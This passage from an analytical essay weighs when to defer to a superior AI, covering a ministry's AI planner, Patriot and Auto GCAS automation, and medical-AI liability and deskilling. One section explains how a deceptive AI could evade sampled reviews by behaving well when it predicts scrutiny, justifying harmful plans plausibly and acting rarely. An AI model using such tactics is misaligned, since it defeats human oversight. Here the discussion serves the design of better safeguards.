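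These numbers are rough. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to a single observation, so a close fit was almost guaranteed, as they acknowledge. Their finding that lost skill barely returns also comes largely from their assumption that people learn from the skill they already have, with the contribution of outside teaching set at 1%. An army that could borrow instructors from an ally would recover more of its skill than they predict.

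### The chance of finding a fault

The hazard depends above all on whether anyone notices a fault. Suppose a fault affects 50 of the year's 200 decisions, and the ministry reviews a random share, r, of the plans. The catch rate, c, is the chance that a reviewer recognises the fault when looking at a faulty plan. If the reviews are independent, the chance of finding the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − rc)^50.

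A ministry that reviews 20% of plans with a catch rate of 30% finds the fault about 95% of the time, while one that reviews 1% with a catch rate of 10% finds it about 5% of the time. The first ministry still misses 94% of the individual faulty plans, but it usually finds the fault because the fault recurs and reviewers have to catch it only once.

This difference alone can determine whether deferring to the same AI system is worthwhile. Suppose the system has about a 0.53% chance each year of developing a fault that will cause the catastrophe unless someone finds it. With the careless review, the added hazard is 0.5 percentage points, and deferral causes 50,000 expected deaths. With the careful review, the added hazard is about 0.024 points, or 2,400 expected deaths, and deferral is worthwhile. The calculation assumes that people find the fault before it causes the catastrophe and can then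 do without the system.

Reviewing more plans can lower the chance of finding a fault. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who are asked to verify too often may start approving requests by rule of thumb. Suppose the ministry reviews all 200 plans instead of a fifth of them, and its tired reviewers' catch rate falls from 30% to 3%. The chance of finding the fault drops from 95% to 78%. Reviewing every plan is better than reviewing a fifth only if the catch rate stays above 6%.

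The formula greatly overstates the chance of catching a deceptive system, meaning one that conceals its aims from its reviewers. An ordinary fault turns up in reviewed and unreviewed plans alike, but a deceptive system can behave well whenever it predicts a review, in which case the share of plans reviewed hardly matters. It can also give each harmful plan a plausible military justification, which lowers the catch rate. If that rate falls to 1%, reviewing 20% of plans finds the fault less than 10% of the time. The reviews also stop being independent, because a justification that satisfies one officer will probably satisfy the next.

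A deceptive system could also act less often. The careful ministry finds the fault 27% of the time if only five decisions are affected, and 6% of the time if only one is. Reviewing a sample of plans therefore works well against frequent errors but poorly against a system that waits for a single opportunity. To guard against such a system, the ministry needs reviews the system cannot predict, damage reports that do not pass through its software, and limits on what any one plan can set in motion.

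### Smaller and larger catastrophes

The figure of 10 million deaths is as arbitrary as the others, and changing it changes the answer.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even hazard per year | Break-even hazard per deferral | Expected deaths per year at 0.5 points | Expected deaths per year at 0.02 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.8 points | 1 in 25,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 10 million | 0.08 points | 1 in 250,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
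| 8 billion | 0.0001 points | 1 in 200 million | 40 million | 1.6 million |

Deferring is right even at 0.5 points if the worst outcome is a lost war with a million dead. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, deferring is wrong unless the yearly hazard is below one in a million, and no test could establish that the hazard is that low.

Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. People who count those lives as a loss will set the break-even hazard far lower still. Others think morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, so nobody is wronged by never being born. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, explores how much this disagreement matters for the decision to develop AI far more capable than any human. Counting only people now alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting,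 since those people will otherwise die anyway. The paper's online introduction adds that a full answer would have to consider other factors, including the view that we should minimise the risk of extinction.

Bostrom's conclusion does not apply to the ministry, because in his calculation the possible benefit is also enormous. The technology might greatly extend the lives of everyone alive, whereas the AI strategist would save 8,000 lives a year. Even if only the 8 billion people now alive count, and future generations do not, the break-even hazard is one in a million.

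One objection is that tiny probabilities could then decide what the ministry must do. Suppose extinction would prevent 10,000 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it would equal 10,000 expected deaths, and the ministry would have to let 8,000 people die this year to avoid that chance. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, and it is hard to accept. The reasoning also leaves it unclear what the ministry should do, because someone could claim with equally little evidence that the AI system makes extinction one in a trillion less likely, and the ministry would then have to defer.

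The ministry might choose to ignore any probability below some cut-off. If so, it should apply the cut-off to the policy as a whole, over as many years as the policy will last. Applying it to single deferrals would repeat the mistake of Parfit's reactor engineer. The ministry can also ask for a specific account of how planning software could lead to the outcome. There is such an account for a war that kills 10 million people, particularly if the system plans operations against a nuclear power. The account for extinction is more speculative. The case for restraint is stronger if it does not depend on extinction, and at 0.5 points, 10 million deaths are enough to support it.

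### The value of keeping the choice open

The ministry may be able to learn more about the hazard before it commits itself. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this kind of choice for natural land, which a developer can build on later but cannot easily restore. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out their model in two periods. Someone who decides now has to pick the option that is better on average, while someone who waits for the facts can pick whichever option turns out better. The average result of waiting is therefore never lower than that of deciding now, and the difference is the option value (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value).

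Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that full deferral adds 0.5 points a year to the hazard and a 90% chance that it adds 0.02. The expected increase is 0.068 points, or 6,800 deaths a year, so deferring still appears to save a net 1,200 lives a year. Suppose also that full deferral means closing the staff college permanently, that the ministry is planning for ten years, and that a one-year audit would show which figure is correct.

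- **Defer at once:** the ministry gains 1,200 expected lives a year for ten years, or 12,000.
- **Wait for the audit:** there is a 90% chance that the hazard is low, in which case the ministry gains 6,000 a year for nine years, or 54,000. Otherwise it never defers and gains nothing. The average is 48,600.
- **Wait without an audit:** the ministry learns nothing and defers a year late, for a gain of 10,800.

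The option value is 37,800 lives, the difference between waiting with the audit and waiting without it. These sums count later lives the same as present ones and leave out the chance that a catastrophe ends the ten years early. The ministry should wait, even though the average hazard is below the break-even level.

The averages do not show, however, that 8,000 people die in the first year of waiting whom the AI system would have saved. Waiting is defensible only if the ministry is learning something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, sets three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing. A ministry that postpones deferral year after year with no audit under way therefore cannot appeal to option value.

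The ministry may also be able to avoid this loss. If it defers in the first year but keeps the college open and its staff in practice through exercises, it also saves that year's 1,200 expected lives and can still go back to deciding for itself. The option value comes from being able to go back, and refusing to defer is only one way to protect that ability.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this depends on people being able to learn about the risks without using the technology. If harms are discovered only through use and adoption can be reversed, faster adoption can be better, even for a planner who expects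 the technology to do more harm than good. If adoption can't be reversed, there is again reason for caution.

For the ministry, the answer depends on the kind of fault it fears. Clumsy planning in bad weather will show up in use, probably as small failures, so Gans's argument applies. Gans assumes that a period without visible harm should make the planner more confident, but a deceptive system may produce no small failures, so a year without visible harm is only weak evidence that it is safe. The ministry would learn more by testing the system in simulated wars, if the system cannot tell them from real ones.

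### Two formal models of delegation

Two recent models treat delegation to AI as a problem in decision theory. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to hand a decision to an agent that knows more but may have different aims. They prove that being willing to hand over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. That is, if you learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, you would have to adopt its preference between any two acts.

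Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. Alice loses money on average by opening it, so on her own she never does. Bob can rule out one of the amounts before choosing. He is more cautious than Alice and charges her 50 dollars, but she still does better by letting him decide. In another example, Bob also has better information, but he overvalues or undervalues the contents by a few dollars, and Alice does better by deciding for herself. Deferring is worthwhile if the agent's extra knowledge outweighs the effect of its different aims on the decisions it will actually face. By this test, the ministry could reasonably defer on supply routes without being willing to defer on everything.

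Herrmann and colleagues also allow for what they call reach, which means that a more capable agent may face different decisions from the ones a person would. The figure of 8,000 lives saved leaves this out, because it assumes 200 operations a year whoever plans them. If better plans lead the ministry to launch 240 operations, the AI system will still save 40 lives in each one, but 48,000 people will die over the year, as many as in 200 operations planned by the staff.

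Their model covers whether to delegate, and they leave sequences of decisions to future work. Yan, Roze and colleagues study such a sequence in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, first released in September 2026. In the paper's model, a supervisor switches a project between human direction and an autonomous AI system, paying a fee for each switch. Errors cluster because each one temporarily makes others more likely. Yan and colleagues found some evidence of this in records of AI coding agents, where knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones.

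They then trained a supervisor in simulation to decide when to switch, and it did better than leaving either the human or the AI system permanently in charge. When the project began under AI control, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% with error clustering at half its baseline strength to 46.4% at baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times baseline. The human share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% as the fixed cost of human control rose from three quarters of its baseline to one and a quarter times baseline. Higher switching fees made the supervisor more likely to stay with whichever side had started in charge.

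This rule suits a ministry that worries about visible mistakes. The ministry should take over after a cluster of errors and hand back control after a quiet period. But Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly, so their rule does not cover hidden faults or deception. It could be the wrong rule for a deceptive system, because it returns control to the AI after a long quiet period. They note that if errors came to light late, steady supervision might be worth more.

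People don't lose skill by delegating in either model. Alice is as good at judging boxes after a thousand delegations as after one, and the human in Yan and colleagues' model is reliable however long the AI system has been in charge. Their switching fee comes closest to the ministry's problem because it penalises a return to human control, but the fee is constant, whereas the ministry's losses from switching back grow with every year that its staff are out of practice. Taking back all 200 decisions would lead to 8,000 more deaths in the first year if the ministry acted at once, and 15,600 if it waited three years.

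## Two automated defences: collision avoidance in fighters and Patriot batteries

Armed forces have long deferred to machines in a few tasks for which people are too slow. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It has saved at least 12 pilots. Patriot batteries shoot down missiles and aircraft. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot apparently stopped all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also killed three coalition airmen. Both systems are far simpler than a superior AI strategist, since they follow rules that engineers wrote in advance and do not plan operations. But unlike the ministry's AI system, they have a record in actual use.

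### How Auto GCAS works

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixed on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the system it describes can prevent 98% of them. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when nothing is wrong, and it cannot help a pilot who has passed out.

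Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether it is about to crash. If it predicts a crash, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up, as *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains. The system waits until the last moment when this will still work, and the pilot resumes flying afterwards. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything to trigger the recovery, but can override it. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada, about six months apart, and survived. In one case, the system took over at about 2,600 feet.

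The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* ranks avoiding the ground last among the system's three main priorities. The first is to do no harm, so a recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or send it out of control. The second is to stay out of the pilot's way. If the system cannot tell whether the aircraft is in danger, or whether a recovery would help, it does nothing. Constant needless recoveries might lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

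A system that intervened more readily might save a few pilots who would crash with this one. The designers accept that risk so that pilots will leave the system on. Their policy may lose a life in a single case to save more lives overall. A ministry would justify having its staff plan some operations without AI in the same way.

AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These numbers are small but much more reliable than the ministry's estimate of 40 lives per operation, because a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash. The US Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

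### Why this deferral is easy to accept

The pilot gives up control for one short manoeuvre and makes every other decision in the flight. Engineers can also test the manoeuvre thoroughly, because the hazard is stationary ground, not an opponent who might try to deceive them. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that test crews flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project. Engineers later adjusted the predictions and altitude margins. A fault that spoiled one recovery in 500 would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 representative trials.

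An air force could also remove the system without much difficulty. Pilots still avoid the ground themselves on every flight, so they keep the skill. They might be tempted to fly more recklessly with the system on board, but it intervenes so late and abruptly that relying on it would repeatedly interrupt their missions. One more recovery, or even a thousand more, therefore adds almost no hazard. The argument from repetition fails here at its first premise, because deferring does not weaken people's ability to do without the machine.

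### Why Patriot had an automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how the automatic mode came about. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

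Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Failing to stop a nuclear warhead would have been so disastrous that a high risk of false alarms was acceptable. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and the radar picture is more ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

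That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for people to direct each one. An attack can also include more missiles than an operator can handle. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, notes that the guns that defend warships at close range have an automatic mode for such attacks.

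A single missed interception can kill many people. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a Scud attack that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Patriot failed to intercept the missile because of a timing error in software that had run too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but had not prioritised it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

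Hawley thinks the apparent success against Scuds made the Army complacent. It kept using the automatic mode while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. This looks partly like a ratchet. New threats gave the Army a good reason to automate more, but the cuts in training also made crews less able to overrule the system, whether or not its software had improved.

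### The three incidents of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing failures:

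- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

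The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. A later report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), puts the time at less than ten seconds, which would make the crew's decision easier to excuse. In both accounts, the crew acted as the Army had trained them to.

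After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had told his family in his last email that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

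Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Because they were relying on similar radar data, the three groups gave little more protection than one would have.

In the remaining incident, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody died. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. These false alarms had made friendly pilots a greater danger to the batteries.

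### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war. Up to 40 American and 22 allied fire units took part. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

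Patriot's safety record looks much worse per engagement than per sortie. It shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties, but American batteries made only 11 engagements and destroyed a friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18%. The rate per engagement is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm. Premise 1 of the single-case argument, that the machine is demonstrably better at decisions of this kind, therefore has to be applied carefully. Patriot was better than people at intercepting missiles, but nobody had shown that it was better at telling missiles from friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

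The Board identified three main shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, warning aircraft and naval air defences shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack much better than a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

Hawley's inquiry for the Army found that earlier tests had revealed the classification errors, but engineers had not fully corrected them and crews had not learned about them in training. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training for drilling routines at the expense of judgement. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". The result was automation bias, but he blames designers, trainers and commanders more than the crews. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns about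 this institutional failure.

*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They put off most testing with operators until the design was nearly finished and hard to change. On this account, better crews would not have helped much, because any crew would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer's classification. This seems right for the false missile track, but less so for the Tornado, if the crew really had a minute and waiting would have cleared up the error. In either case, it achieves little to give the final decision to a person who sees only the computer's conclusions.

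### The case for Patriot

The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot units also held their fire against six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

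Critics thought the test was too easy. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Iraq fired no Scuds, only slower missiles that were easier to hit, and that Patriot could not deal with low-flying cruise missiles. The Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but added that their short range, and the need to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons, made them harder targets than they seemed.

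Nobody knows how many more people would have died with a slower system, but the Dhahran strike, which killed 28, gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose slower procedures would have spared all three airmen but raised the chance of one hit as deadly as Dhahran. If they raised it by more than about 11 percentage points (3 divided by 28), they would on average have led to more deaths than they prevented. With nine missiles to stop, an increase of that size is quite plausible, and a chemical warhead could have killed far more people.

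This is a good argument for automatic interception, but not for everything the Army did. The Tornado's crew died because of broad classification criteria, a faulty transponder, missing codes and a Patriot crew trained to fire early, not because ballistic missiles require a fast response. The Army could have corrected most of these problems and still stopped all nine missiles.

### What changed afterwards

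After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, first responded by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for each engagement, and ballistic missiles often arrive before it can be given. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so no one died as a result, but the coalition had given up much of its protection to prevent another error. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

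Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) explains that the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which, when switched on, requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It does the same job as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks that helped cause the loss of the F/A-18. The Army also strengthened checks higher up the chain of command, taught crews to question the computer's classifications, and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. In Britain, the head of the RAF's Strike Command called for a check of every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

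Training improved less than equipment. Teaching soldiers when to withhold consent takes much longer than adding a consent button to a control station. Hawley found that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they could become expert. In an operational test of new Patriot software in 2006, crews again made errors like those of 2003, including simulated attacks on friendly aircraft.

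### Scope, feedback, clear errors and practice

Two cases are too few to show which difference between them mattered most. Auto GCAS also has an easier task, because it avoids stationary terrain, while a Patriot battery must distinguish moving threats from friendly aircraft. Still, several features of Auto GCAS would make other deferrals safer.

The fighters' collision-avoidance system has a narrow scope, and its mistakes endanger the pilots who leave it switched on. Patriot crews deferred partly to protect themselves and the troops around them, but much of the risk of error fell on aircrew who had no say. Patriot's automatic mode also gave the Army little choice about which tasks to automate. The Army needed the computer's speed to guide interceptors, but in using the automatic mode it also relied on the computer to identify enemies. A better design would separate identification from guidance,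 so that people could decide early whether a target was hostile and leave the rest to the computer.

Auto GCAS also provides feedback after each use. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) points to a cockpit recording of one rescue, and engineers can usually question the pilot as well. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) reports that test crews at Edwards Air Force Base met a trainee whom the system had saved. By contrast, Patriot seldom fired, so crews could operate it for years and not learn how often its alarms were false. Tests did produce this information, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

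Errors are also easier to recognise in the cockpit than in a Patriot battery. A pilot knows at once if the aircraft has pulled up for no reason. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down the F/A-18 knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. Errors by an AI strategist could be even harder to recognise, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out.

Finally, fighter pilots practise the skill they would need without the machine, while Patriot operators spent most of their time watching a screen. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, but Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are hard to simulate. A ministry that hopes to keep its planners competent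 through exercises alone would face the same problem. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises, and a planning staff would need similar training.

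## Medical diagnosis: when the law requires the better machine

Pilots and Patriot crews defer to machines mainly because people are too slow. Doctors may soon have to defer for a reason closer to the commander's, which is that the machine's judgement is better. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that American law will turn this into an obligation, and that medicine could become worse as a result. Froomkin and Kerr are law professors and Pineau is a computer scientist. Their argument runs as follows:

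1. Once an AI system is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, malpractice law will require hospitals to use it.
2. A doctor who overrides the system will risk losing a lawsuit if the patient does badly.
3. Hospitals will need fewer specialists, so fewer doctors will train in the specialty.
4. New medical data will come mostly from decisions that the machine made, so its errors will be harder to see.

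This is close to the argument from repetition, but it adds a reason why hospitals would defer every time, which is that deferring is legally safer. They would do so even if their doctors had never heard of a duty to defer.

### How the better machine becomes compulsory

Patients can claim damages for malpractice when a doctor's work falls below the standard of care, which is the skill and judgement of a reasonably competent doctor in the same situation. New technology can change this standard quickly. In 1910 a court in Washington State did not regard a doctor's failure to take an X-ray as clear proof of negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for first responders in 1988, only about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use.

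Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to spread more easily than most medical inventions. A hospital can send a scan to a remote computer, probably at a low cost per patient, without installing an expensive machine or retraining its surgeons. A hospital that still relied on its own doctors would then have no good excuse for using a less accurate method.

The law can also keep requiring a technology for too long. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heart during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined these predictions, but courts continued to find against doctors who had not used the monitoring. A legal duty to defer to an AI system could similarly outlast the evidence that the system is better.

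Doctors take a greater legal risk by overriding the AI than by following it. A doctor who follows it and turns out to be wrong has still met the standard of care, unless the diagnosis was obviously absurd, but one who wrongly overrides it has departed from that standard. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI about 100 patients and is right about 60 of them. Overriding it every time would give 20 more patients the correct diagnosis than deferring would, but it would expose the doctor to 40 possible lawsuits instead of hardly any.

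### Fewer specialists

At first, hospitals would pay for the AI system and keep all their doctors to check it. They would save money only if each doctor checked more cases, which would make the checks more superficial. The doctor would still be liable for whatever went wrong. Froomkin and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Eventually, insurers and hospitals might decide that the checks were not worth paying for.

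Medical students would expect this and choose other specialties. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. The early evidence was mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI discouraged many students from radiology, but in the United States the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in 2017–18 was the highest since 2010.

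Training can also suffer while a specialty thrives. Froomkin and colleagues cite Matthew Beane's study of robotic surgery, in which the robots left trainees with so little to do that only a minority became competent. Those who did often bent the rules to get practice. A hospital could overlook the poor training for years because its senior surgeons had learned to operate before the robots came.

### Diagnostic monoculture

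In what Froomkin and colleagues call a diagnostic monoculture, medicine and the law have standardised on one mechanised approach to diagnosis in a specialty. Doctors then make few independent judgements, so there is little to compare the machine's diagnoses with.

Suppose the AI system makes the diagnoses but doctors still choose the treatments. When a manufacturer releases a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably read the new images straight away, but the AI needs a large new set of images labelled by experts, and by then few experts may be left. An old system can sometimes label the data for a new one. For skin cancer, a clinic could photograph each mole with both the old camera and the new one, then use the old system's diagnosis to label the new photograph. Doing the same with CT scans would expose thousands of patients to extra radiation.

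The problem is worse if the AI also chooses the treatment. If it always prescribes the same drugs for a certain cancer, nobody finds out whether radiotherapy would have worked better. Doctors would still discover some errors quickly, as when a surgeon operates and finds no tumour. But a missed tumour may go undetected for years, during which the system could keep making the same mistake.

Froomkin and colleagues claim that nobody could be confident that the system was still as good as when the courts made it compulsory, or that it was still improving. They do not claim that it must become less accurate. They also acknowledge that human medicine has a similar problem, because doctors cannot ethically withhold treatment from patients with deadly diseases just to create a control group.

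### The remedies and their cost

A control group diagnosed by doctors alone would show whether the AI was still better. But if it was, those patients would receive worse care, and nobody knows how large the group would have to be or how long the experiment should last. Hospitals could instead divide patients among several AI systems, each with its own database. Every patient would then benefit from AI, but each system would learn from less data and would probably be less accurate.

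Competing systems could also share one database and use different methods. Weather forecasters do something similar when they combine several models to predict a hurricane's path. But diagnostic systems are expensive to build and cheap to use, which favours a single dominant supplier. Companies also want to keep their medical data to themselves, so the law might have to force them to share it.

Another proposal is to tax diagnostic AI and use the money to employ a corps of expert radiologists. They would monitor the AI's accuracy, label new training data, do research and respond to emergencies. This would cost less than preserving the whole profession. But there would be no market from which to judge how many experts the country needed, and recruiting and training them would be difficult. A ministry that keeps a small planning staff in reserve would have the same trouble deciding how large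 that staff should be.

Froomkin and colleagues also consider protecting doctors who override the AI unless they are grossly negligent. This would remove the asymmetry, but doctors would probably override correct diagnoses more often. They prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. Courts would not treat an override as negligent in itself, but would still ask whether it was reasonable.

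They call this the "least-worst" solution and admit that it will be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. Some patients might no longer be able to afford care. The solution might also produce too little data, since the AI can learn only from cases in which the doctor corrected a real mistake. If the AI is wrong about 10% of patients and doctors catch a quarter of its errors, there are 25 useful corrections per 1,000 patients. If it is wrong about 2%, there are only five, so each correction costs more as the machine improves.

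### Berz on when a duty arises

Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that under English law, an AI's better average performance is not enough to create a duty to defer to it. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued, and it may do worse for types of patients who were rare in its training data. A patient who sued would have to show that the AI's advantage held in their own case, which is seldom possible.

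Berz argues that doctors can have a duty to follow an AI recommendation only if the system has regulatory approval, suits the patient, and has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. Doctors could still depart from it, but they would have to give a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the system is unreliable for patients of this kind. Berz concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI.

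This disagreement is partly about timing. Froomkin and colleagues start from a system already shown to be better, and Berz accepts that using such a system could one day be part of ordinary competence. Her point about individual doctors also weakens as the machine improves, because fewer doctors can plausibly claim to outperform it.

Froomkin and colleagues differ from Berz mainly over systems that nobody can interpret. They expect an excellent record to create a duty even if the system cannot explain its decisions. Berz thinks a recommendation that a doctor cannot question is a poor basis for a duty to comply. Her rule would keep doctors in the habit of checking, but some patients would suffer if their doctors rejected an opaque system that was right.

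Berz also cites evidence that human judgement can still add accuracy. In a study of 2,100 realistic case descriptions, groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors, but mixed groups did better than people or AI systems alone because people and AI systems made different mistakes. This supports requiring a human role even without considering long-run risks. However, the benefit would shrink if doctors trained on the AI's answers and came to make the same mistakes.

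### The Polish colonoscopy study

Froomkin and colleagues could only predict that doctors would lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the first evidence of this loss from routine care. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

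Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial in which they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at these centres, who had 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared the endoscopists' results over about three months before the centres introduced the AI and three months after.

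| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size could be small or very large.

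In the later period, the AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points, but doctors using it found no more than they had found on their own before it arrived. Part of the AI's apparent advantage may therefore come from a decline in the doctors' own skill, just as the gap between the ministry's AI system and its staff grows when the staff are out of practice.

These doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the later period without AI, so they were not out of practice. If the AI caused the decline, it more likely did so by changing how they worked. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. If so, a ministry could not assume that planning some operations unaided would keep its officers skilled.

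### Weaknesses of the before-and-after design

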